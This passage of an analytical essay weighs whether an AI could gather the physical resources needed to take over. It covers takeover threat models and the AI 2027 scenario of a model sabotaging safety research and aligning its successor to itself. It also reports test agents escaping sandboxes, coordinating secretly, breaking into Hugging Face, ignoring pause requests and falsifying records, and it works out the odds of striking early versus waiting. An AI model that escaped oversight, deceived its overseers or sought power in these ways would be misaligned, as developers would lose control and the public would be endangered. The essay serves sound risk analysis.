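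Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The result is a good reason to expect faster progress, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

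Others were more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected to forecasts based on tidy benchmark tasks. He pointed to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handled much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted. METR's finding is compatible with this, since it concerned a different company and well-specified tests. But performance on messy work matters more to the bootstrapping objection, because winning resources from people who may resist is very messy work.

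Even Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless something slows development. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so if such a system then doubled it within one year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

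### Patel, Erdil and the feedback loop

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that podcast, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he changed his mind after watching AI solve one famous mathematical problem after another. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

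Patel acknowledges that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but argues that this will hold it back less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want a training method that works, and they can test whether it does. Much of the progress in AI so far has come from persistence and combining known ideas, which suits current AI.

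In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of this happening on a large scale over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

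Patel's argument is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of AI research. It is weaker evidence of how quickly the remaining improvements will get harder to find, which determines whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is too close to that threshold to give either side much support. METR's finding favours Patel, but progress at twice the old speed is still far short of an explosion, and Anthropic's supply of computing power was not fixed.

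Their disagreement also affects whether AI gains ability before it gains resources. If Patel is right about the feedback loop, AI's ability could grow much faster than the resources it controls. If Erdil is right, further progress will need more chips, data and investment, so ability and physical resources will grow at closer to the same pace, and businesses will have longer to hand work over to AI.

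Even on Patel's view, the first superhuman system could start with substantial resources. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August 2026 discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, describes how those two companies could come to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. An AI that one of them put in charge of its research could start with a large share of the world's processors, whereas a copy that escaped onto rented servers would have to find its own.

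## One system starting from scratch

The bootstrapping objection is strongest against an AI that has to find its own servers, money and machines. In the story nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement", such an AI wins anyway. A small team builds an AI that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little hardware, in a world otherwise much like today's. The AI escapes and soon controls everything. This is a takeover from scratch, a bid for power by a system that begins with little beyond the computers it runs on. Kruel had this kind of story in mind when he asked where the AI's resources would come from.

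The story was common a decade or two ago. According to Steven Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*, most AI safety researchers now place it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, still believes most of it. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns the way the brain does, and does not think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He argues that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple, because its design has to fit in the human genome, and yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

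Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card. He thinks getting from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The developers would probably still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, so nobody would have given it a company to run or a bank account. It would therefore start with few resources, as premise 4 of the objection assumes. But Byrnes also expects that tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, so people might stop many bids for power and still miss one.

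Much of this depends on his prediction about language models, which he does not defend in the essay. The forecasters in the previous section expect today's methods to lead to superintelligence fairly soon. If they are right, the first superintelligent system will run in a large company's data centres, and the basement story will apply only to a copy that escapes.

### What each stage needs from the physical world

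Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the standard version of the story. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes it in four stages. The last column of this table adds what each stage would require beyond the AI's own thinking.

| Stage | What happens | Physical requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the critical point | Researchers build an AI that gets better and better at improving itself | Computers and electricity, which the researchers supply |
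| Self-improvement | The AI takes over the work of improving itself and becomes superintelligent | The same computers, if better software is enough; otherwise more chips |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it has to | Servers, money, helpers and eventually laboratories or factories, all without attracting attention |
| Open action | The AI carries out its plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition | Enough force to win, and enough industry to keep itself running afterwards |

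The first two stages can take place inside one building, at someone else's expense. The objection is mainly about the third, when the AI has to collect the resources it needs for the fourth while people can still shut it down.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. To count as a superpower, an ability must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The bootstrapping objection would have little force against an AI with all six, but an AI could hardly have all six at the start. Strategy, hacking and manipulation are mostly thinking, so a system on a few hundred computers might conceivably become better at them than everyone else put together. But it could not out-produce the world economy on those computers, however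 well it planned.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, objected to the idea that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule over mice. He also pointed out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, with no spectacular gain in power.

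Readers in the group's discussion added that humans owe much of their power to culture, meaning the knowledge and tools that people have built up over thousands of years. An AI can learn most of the knowledge by reading, but the tools belong to people.

In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledged this gap. It said that any takeover story has to explain how an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" gains control of a lot of physical resources, and asked the public for ideas that would be plausible with technology from the next 15 years. Some readers were unimpressed, and one said that without stated assumptions about technology and motives, the institute was asking for horror stories.

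Another reader wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, gets all the big companies' business and takes over the world. The joke is that a machine with a monopoly on spreadsheets would have been powerful in 1920, but by the time anyone could build one, everybody had spreadsheets. A takeover story can have the same flaw if the AI has an invention that the rest of the world lacks. This criticism applies better to slow-takeoff stories than to Byrnes's, in which there may be no time for anyone else to catch up.

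### The shortcut: machines that copy themselves

The most common proposal for closing the gap is self-replicating technology, usually microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. The AI would design the first ones and get a small laboratory to make them. They would then multiply and build better machines, until the AI had an industry of its own.

Exponential growth explains the appeal of this scenario. Going from one gram of machinery to a million tonnes takes about 40 doublings, or 40 days if the machines double every day. If people have a 10% chance each month of discovering the project and ending it, the AI has about an 87% chance of lasting those 40 days. A business that doubled once a year would need 40 years to grow as much, and at the same monthly risk it would have essentially no chance of lasting that long.

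Copying also lets the machines recover from losses. If a storm destroys a tenth of them, the rest build replacements within hours. But every copy has the same design, so a countermeasure that stops one may stop all of them. The need for raw materials and energy could also slow their growth long before they reached a million tonnes.

Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. Living cells copy themselves using ordinary materials, so self-replication at that scale does not break any law of physics. But a bacterium makes only more bacteria, while the AI would need something that starts from a biology laboratory and ends up making chips, power stations and robots. Humans might need thousands of years to develop that, or it might be impossible. A superintelligence might develop it quickly if the obstacles are intellectual, but it can't if they are physical.

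### Who would run the power plants?

An AI that took over quickly would also need to keep the electricity on. If it killed nearly everyone, for instance with an engineered disease, almost nobody would be left to deliver fuel, replace worn parts or repair a transformer after a storm. The grid would probably fail within days, and the data centres would stop soon afterwards, leaving the AI unable to pursue any long-term goals.

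This is a good reason to doubt that an AI seeking power would strike early. It is a weaker reason to doubt catastrophe in general, because an AI with no interest in its own survival would not care about the power plants, and destroying things usually takes fewer resources than controlling them. A reader who answered the institute's request made a similar distinction about Stuxnet, malicious software that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It could break the centrifuges, but it did not let anyone take over Iran's nuclear programme to build bombs.

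The problem also disappears if the AI leaves the workers alive. An AI that ruled by bribery or threats could keep engineers working, as conquerors have usually done with farmers, but it would then depend on people who might turn against it.

Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that AIs could wipe out humanity and rebuild industry by themselves after very little preparation. One thought experiment in support of this view begins just after every human has dropped dead. A single AI remains, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip attached to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots search houses for more chips and panels, and each set they find runs another copy of the AI. They build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last about 30 years and graphics chips can last for decades, so the AIs have plenty of time before they need to manufacture anything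 difficult.

Making chips looks like the hardest part, since a modern chip factory relies on suppliers all over the world. But that industry developed to make chips cheaply, and a simpler one might do if cost did not matter. Today's most advanced factories print patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with equipment that is far easier to make, but it is very slow. No company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with this equipment to make up for its slowness, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline could.

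The AI in the thought experiment has its own solar panel, so it could keep running after the power failed, whereas an AI in a data centre would shut down long before it could build a factory. A lot therefore depends on how much hardware the AI needs. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system can run on about one graphics card, the world already has enough chips for an enormous number of copies. A few rooftop panels could not power a system that needed thousands of linked processors.

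Relying on two robots is also risky. Cheap robots can already vacuum, make coffee and cook a simple meal when a person controls them, but if one of the two breaks, only the other can repair it, and if both break, the AI can do nothing except think. A more cautious starting kit would be a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as handy as people. An AI could get these fairly easily in an economy that already ran on robots, but it would find this much harder starting from scratch today.

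Once the people were gone, though, it would matter much less if the AI were slow and clumsy. The objection depends on discovery being dangerous, and nobody would be left to discover the AI. If 20 homemade chip factories failed, it could build another. The argument about simple methods therefore answers the objection for the period after a takeover. Before that, the AI would still have to obtain the robots and a weapon, and keep both secret.

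### Research, weapons and followers

Sceptics say that stories of this kind also exaggerate what intelligence can do in research, in making weapons and in persuading people.

The world now publishes more than a hundred times as many academic papers a year as it did about seventy years ago, yet science has not obviously sped up. Perhaps progress depends less on the amount of thinking than on instruments, data and institutions. Go, which AlphaZero mastered in about a day by playing against itself, is a misleading comparison for science because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Scientists have to test their ideas in the real world, which may take months.

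The number of papers is a poor measure of useful thinking, however. In many industries, costs fall predictably as companies put more effort into a technology. AIs could also exchange ideas much faster than human scientists do. The recent mathematical results that changed Patel's mind show that more machine thinking can greatly speed up discovery, at least where a computer can check the answer. Where it cannot, the sceptics have a stronger case. Even in Davidson and Houlden's model of software research, a shortage of computing power for experiments wasted much of the extra thinking. Laboratory experiments would probably hold an AI back more, since extra thinking does not make cells and materials react faster.

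Weapons take years to design and build. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI might cut those times a lot, since budgets, contracts and committees cause part of the delay. But a government that orders a fighter already has factories, engineers and test pilots, while an AI starting from scratch would have to find all of them and explain what they were for. These examples are good evidence against an AI secretly building an air force, but much weaker evidence against it making a weapon that one small laboratory could produce.

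Leaders such as Napoleon won followers partly through physical presence and personal courage, which an AI speaking through a screen may not be able to match. The AI could hire a human to speak for it, but it would then depend on that person's loyalty. If it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts.

Defenders of the takeover story point to dictators such as Stalin, who was not superintelligent and could have been jailed, but ended up ruling the Soviet Union. Before that, however, he was already general secretary of the ruling party, a post he used to promote allies, and the state he took over had been built by other people. He also spent years making and breaking alliances. His career is a good model for an AI that already has an important position and can wait.

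Hitler is a better example of starting with almost nothing. In 1920 he controlled a tiny share of the world's wealth and power, and 20 years later he had conquered much of Europe. He did not need secrecy, either. After his failed coup in 1923, a court sentenced him to five years in prison, but he was free before the end of 1924. Like Cortés, he was lucky in his opponents. An AI caught attempting a coup might not get a second chance, although a company that had spent billions on it could be tempted to retrain it instead of deleting it.

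### What AI agents can already get for themselves

Premise 4 is about what an AI has when it starts. Byrnes points to the opportunities around it that nobody has used yet, such as profitable trades that no one has made, chips that no one has secured or rented, and people whom no one has persuaded. He calls these opportunities "free energy", a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. A world with no free energy for an ordinary person may still contain a huge amount for a superintelligence.

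In a slow takeoff, weaker AIs have years to make the profitable trades and fix the security flaws, which leaves fewer opportunities for a newcomer. In a fast takeoff, an AI starts with less power but finds more of these opportunities still open. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems will make the trades and fix the flaws first. Byrnes doubts that a gradual takeoff would help much, because each big jump in ability would reveal opportunities that earlier systems could not use.

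Acquiring free energy is still risky, because each attempt may expose the AI's bid for power. Some kinds are also much scarcer than others. Unclaimed money and computing time are common, but few robot factories are idle.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks an AI would have to complete to copy itself and keep running without help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The models were best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access to them.

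RepliBench, a set of these tests, has 20 families of tasks. In an early round with seven models, the best one scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9. AISI counted a task as a success if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do something at all, but it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which contradicts the bootstrapping objection. With ten independent attempts, a model needs only a 7% success rate per attempt to have an even chance of passing. An AI that had to get each step right the first time would do far worse than its score suggests.

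In the same round, the models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the kind of identity check that banks use. AISI concluded that the models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help.

Cryptocurrency offers a way round this. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent could receive payments in its own digital wallet and spend them on computing power, storage and copies of itself. The design includes reserves to absorb failures, so an agent needs spare resources even to stay in business. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers, sell a content delivery service and use the income to rent more. The developers tested the software on a realistic replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full launch,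 so the test did not expose it to real competitors, police or angry customers.

Copying has improved fastest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could install a working copy of an AI on another machine. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The target machines had no real defences.

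*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help an AI escape control. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers only models released by mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

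None of these tests followed an agent that had to support itself financially for months while people tried to shut it down. Ordinary monitoring can catch a careless agent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations.

The results support the claim a commenter made to Kruel, that an AI could spread to a few hundred computers. A capable agent can probably find poorly defended machines and rent others with cryptocurrency, and newer models will be better at it. But these tests all concern software and money, so they provide almost no evidence that an agent could acquire a laboratory or a factory without anyone asking for the customer's identity.

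### The discovery that would defeat the objection

The objection is strong against a single system starting from scratch if the plan requires large physical things such as an army, a chip factory or thousands of robots, but weak if the plan is only for the AI to survive as software.

The self-replicating machines described earlier would defeat the objection. If one small laboratory could start them, and they could eventually support the AI without human industry, the AI would not need a large fortune to begin with, or people to run the power plants later. Other discoveries would help less. A general method for breaking encryption, for example, might give the AI access to most of the world's computers at once, but people would still own the buildings and could cut the power. The AI would also need people to keep the power on.

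The AI would probably need to run experiments to make this discovery, and each one could expose it. Suppose every experiment has a chance *p* of producing working machines and a chance *q* of exposing the AI and ending its bid for power. If the AI keeps experimenting until one of these happens, its chance of success is roughly *p*/(*p* + *q*).

| Chance that an experiment works | 1% chance of exposure each time | 5% chance of exposure each time |
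| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |

This plan has to succeed only once, unlike the earlier ten-step plan, in which every step had to work, so the AI can accept many failures if each is hard to notice. Intelligence also helps directly, because a better theory raises *p*. The objection is not very reassuring if a superintelligence could work out nearly everything from existing papers, since it would then need only a handful of experiments. If it needed thousands, people would probably catch it first, unless it already had a laboratory where that many would look normal.

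## Fast growth inside a large AI company

A leading AI company runs thousands of copies of its AI on some of the best chips in the world. It has them write code and lets them run experiments day and night, so the AI doesn't need to find computers of its own. Much of what an escaped AI would have to do in secret is ordinary work inside the company. A takeoff can therefore be fast without starting from scratch, and premise 4 of the bootstrapping objection, that an AI has no surplus when it begins its bid for power, looks doubtful in this setting.

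In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% is rough because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, but only a very large error could produce such a steep rise.

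### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks such an AI would not have to become superintelligent before it could take over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs no smarter than people could win by outnumbering them.

Karnofsky starts from the premise that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. If a company trained a model around 2036 that could do anything a remote worker can do, he estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions.

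A number like this comes from dividing the computing power that training takes by the amount one copy uses in a year. For example, a model that took 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run would give about 320 million copies for a year. But according to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A human-level model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and the same computing power to run would give about 32,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large company. Karnofsky notes that a later date would make his numbers larger, so an earlier one would make them smaller. The figure of 32,000 is probably too low, because AI companies own far more computing power than one training run takes, and the copies might think much faster than people. Still, the forecast of several hundred million copies on the first day depends on human-level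 AI taking an enormous amount of computing power to train.

Whatever its size, this population would be rich in some things and have almost none of others.

| Resource | What the AIs have at the start | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | The company's data centres, which they use every day | A way to keep running if staff try to switch them off |
| Labour | Many copies doing skilled work around the clock | Hands, whether human or robotic |
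| Access | The company's code, research and internal systems | The legal standing to buy land or sign contracts |
| Factories | None | Plants that make chips, robots and spare parts |
| Energy | Whatever electricity the company buys | Control of power stations, fuel and repair crews |
| Armed force | None | Weapons, or allies who have them |

Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the fastest, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that physical embodiment and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres.

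Karnofsky does not think AIs' lack of these resources would keep people safe. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth would be right to worry, even though the attackers could not physically touch anything there.

The difference is that people on Earth could switch off the AIs' servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it. They would need what he calls an AI headquarters, where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises, might rent the property in their own names so that it looked like an ordinary business. Or the AIs might stay on the company's servers and fake the evidence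 of their activity there. From a headquarters they could recruit more allies, design weapons and build robots, until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

The bootstrapping objection applies to getting a headquarters, because this is the first large asset the AIs would have to acquire for themselves while people could still shut them down. Karnofsky lists several ways to get one but does not estimate how often these methods would fail, or say what people would do after discovering a failed attempt.

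Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%. But copies of the same model are not independent. They might all keep quiet for the same reason, and unlike human conspirators, they would not have to trust strangers. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate against people and leaves why they would to other essays.

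### *AI 2027*: quick to superintelligence, slow to strike

The best-known story of a takeover from inside a company is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in 2025. Lifland revisited it in August 2026 in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

In the story, AI has made software progress 50% faster by early 2026. A year later, it comes close to automating all programming at the leading company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain. China steals OpenBrain's model, and the race between China and the United States tightens. AI then takes over the research, and superintelligence follows automated programming by about a year. Late in 2027, the newest model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with those of its makers, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee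 of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to slow down.

In the ending the team thought more likely, the committee votes to keep racing. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, so by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that it wrongly believes serves the company.

For the next two years life seems fine for most people. Companies and governments hand the AI more and more decisions because it makes them well. Robots build factories that make more robots, in special zones where the United States and China let them operate without restrictions. The two countries agree on a joint AI that is supposed to respect both sides' interests, without realizing that each side's AI is working against its makers. In 2030 the AI releases a bioweapon that kills almost everyone.

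Agent-4 never tries to escape, although people who worry about AI have often assumed that a hostile system would try that first. Lifland explained that Agent-4 would be worse off outside the company. The leading companies hold most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped copy could not seize many without someone noticing, and it would fall behind the AIs that stayed inside. The further it spread, the more likely people would be to discover it and unite against it. By staying, Agent-4 could hope to steer the company and then the government. Lifland thought escape made the most sense for an AI that could not pass its goals on to the next model and so had little to lose.

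Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked why something so capable would then wait two years. Lifland's answer was that it would lose very little by waiting. It considers people extremely unlikely to take back control, and before it gets rid of them it wants to be almost certain that its mines, factories and power plants can run without them. He acknowledged that it might be odd for an AI to be so sure of its control over people and so unsure of its industry, and said the team had not thought much about the exact timing. In his view humanity had already lost by the end of 2027. (He also puts the chance that such an AI would kill everyone at less than half, since keeping people alive would cost it little.)

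Scott Alexander, another co-author, makes the same point in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* on Astral Codex Ten. He considers it outdated to argue about whether an AI could conquer the world from inside a locked box, because companies will put AI to work throughout the economy anyway.

The AI in this story behaves as if the bootstrapping objection were correct. It waits until it has room for error instead of relying on a brilliant plan to work the first time, and it lets people create most of that room.

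Waiting can be worthwhile even when the risk of discovery is high. Suppose an immediate strike would succeed 30% of the time, and a strike two years later 95% of the time. Waiting gives the AI better odds unless people have more than about a 44% chance each year of catching and stopping it. But a model that expects its makers to replace it within six months cannot wait two years. It has to strike early or, like Agent-4, make sure its replacement shares its goals.

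Designing the successor is therefore the most dangerous step in Agent-4's plan. It has to do this while people are watching, and they do catch it misbehaving. The scenario then splits into two endings. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and there is no takeover, although Lifland said that even then people were luckier than they could reasonably have expected. Agent-4 is equally clever and controls the same resources in both endings, so the outcome depends on how people react to the evidence.

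Lifland now expects the leading companies to be closer together than the scenario depicts. Rival companies could use their own AIs to watch for rogue ones, which would make escape harder. The companies would also be racing each other, not just China, so a vote to slow down would be harder to win.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how far AI agents can get from inside a company. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and had no permitted way to contact the others. But all the agents could install software from a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet,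 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | One agent left a note for others during training | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet | One OpenAI team saw this and some of the messages, but the people who later led the response did not grasp what was going on |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service | OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages |
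| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and removed them |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |

Each agent began with very little, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so the group could lose some and continue. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the period from 7 to 13 July. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached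 alone. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the rest. A lone escaped AI could not do that without ending its own project. One agent also handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, so the project continued after the agent that started it had stopped.

The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They were so active that they caused the outage that first brought in the security team. Most had already found answers that would have passed the test, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

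Eleven days passed between the message board of 8 July and administrator access at OpenAI. Hugging Face lost less than that speed might suggest. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. An AI-based monitoring system detected the intrusion. Other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it when it published this account on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

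The incident ended gradually rather than through any single decisive act, and the agents kept none of what they had gained. Many of their runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR's investigators could not determine, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down. Hugging Face closed the weakness and rebuilt the affected machines. A week later OpenAI began stopping the tests, and it locked away the model mainly responsible.

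But 68 days had passed between the first note and the alert of 19 July. In a software explosion at the median pace of Forethought's model, software efficiency would double about six times in that period. The clean-up in early July is also a warning, because the security team found part of the activity and fixed what it could see, but the same problem returned within days. The first discovery therefore only interrupted the bid, whereas discovery ended a bid for good in the race between growth and discovery described earlier.

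The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, and many were stuck on tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though some did practise falsifying their own records. The agents also crashed a service that the whole company could see, which an AI set on secrecy would have tried to avoid.

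### Christiano's case for a takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, treats the incident as a small version of what could come. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people are as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he stressed that no model or set of past cases supports any particular number. He thinks the risk of losing control in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

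He expects AI to accelerate AI research as it has accelerated mathematics, although he told his audience that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. If progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

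He then argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

Christiano's answer to the bootstrapping objection rests mostly on AI's abilities. *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons. Hacking and persuasion need little besides computers. But AIs inside a company lack robots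 and weapons, so they would have to hack them, persuade people to hand them over, or arrange for someone to build them.

He also doubts that people could simply switch the AI off. Gibbs (2026) reports his reasons in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. An AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government took drastic action, the AI could spread confusion so that ordinary people could not tell whether the culprit was an AI, a technology company or the government itself. This is the fog of war again, but here it would mainly hinder the side trying to shut the AI down.

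Shutting AI down might also do too much harm. Countries and companies that stopped using it would fall behind those that carried on. Christiano fears that if a company built a dangerous model and held it back, someone might steal it, and the company would then find it much harder to stay cautious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a more extreme case in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, where people might have to turn off the whole internet to stop an AI that had taken it over. Russell estimates that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people would die once deliveries of food and other goods broke down.

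Russell's figures apply to an AI that has already spread everywhere. Shutting down an AI still confined to one company's data centres would be much less disruptive. Stopping the July tests, for example, delayed OpenAI's research somewhat. Christiano's point about confusion is harder to dismiss at this stage, because OpenAI's staff misunderstood what they had seen for weeks, even though hardly any of the agents were trying to mislead them.

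### Would a small incident grow?

Christiano thinks that a similar incident with a far more capable model could be hard to recover from, because the AI might go on to take control of the company and more. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's worries, suspects that many people reject this step from incident to takeover. He lists several ways such an incident might end sooner: the AI might get its reward and lose interest in the computers it had seized, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage.

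This is the most serious reply to Christiano, and the agents of July fit it well. An AI that wants a high score already has one once it controls the scoring. Overthrowing a government to protect a test result would be far too risky, since each further step would involve more people who might discover it.

Mowshowitz answers that someone would eventually find the tampering and undo it. The AI might therefore compromise the whole company to protect its score, and then try to keep control of the company. That could happen, but at each stage the AI would have to choose a larger risk over a smaller one. A model that cares only about its current task would do better to accept the score it has and stop.

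A model with aims that outlast a single task, such as Agent-4, would have more reason to continue. Nobody can yet reliably check which kind of model a company has built, and Christiano points out that models can recognize a test and change their behaviour. The July incident therefore supports his claim that AI agents can break out and cooperate, but offers little evidence that they would go on to seize power. For the claim about seizing power, he relies on a forecast of how AI's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

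Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, suggests in an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence causing human extinction than about a handful of companies with powerful AI enfeebling the public, though he too would support a pause. A low ceiling would weaken Christiano's argument more than Karnofsky's, which requires only a large enough number of AIs about as capable as people.

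### Which half of the objection survives

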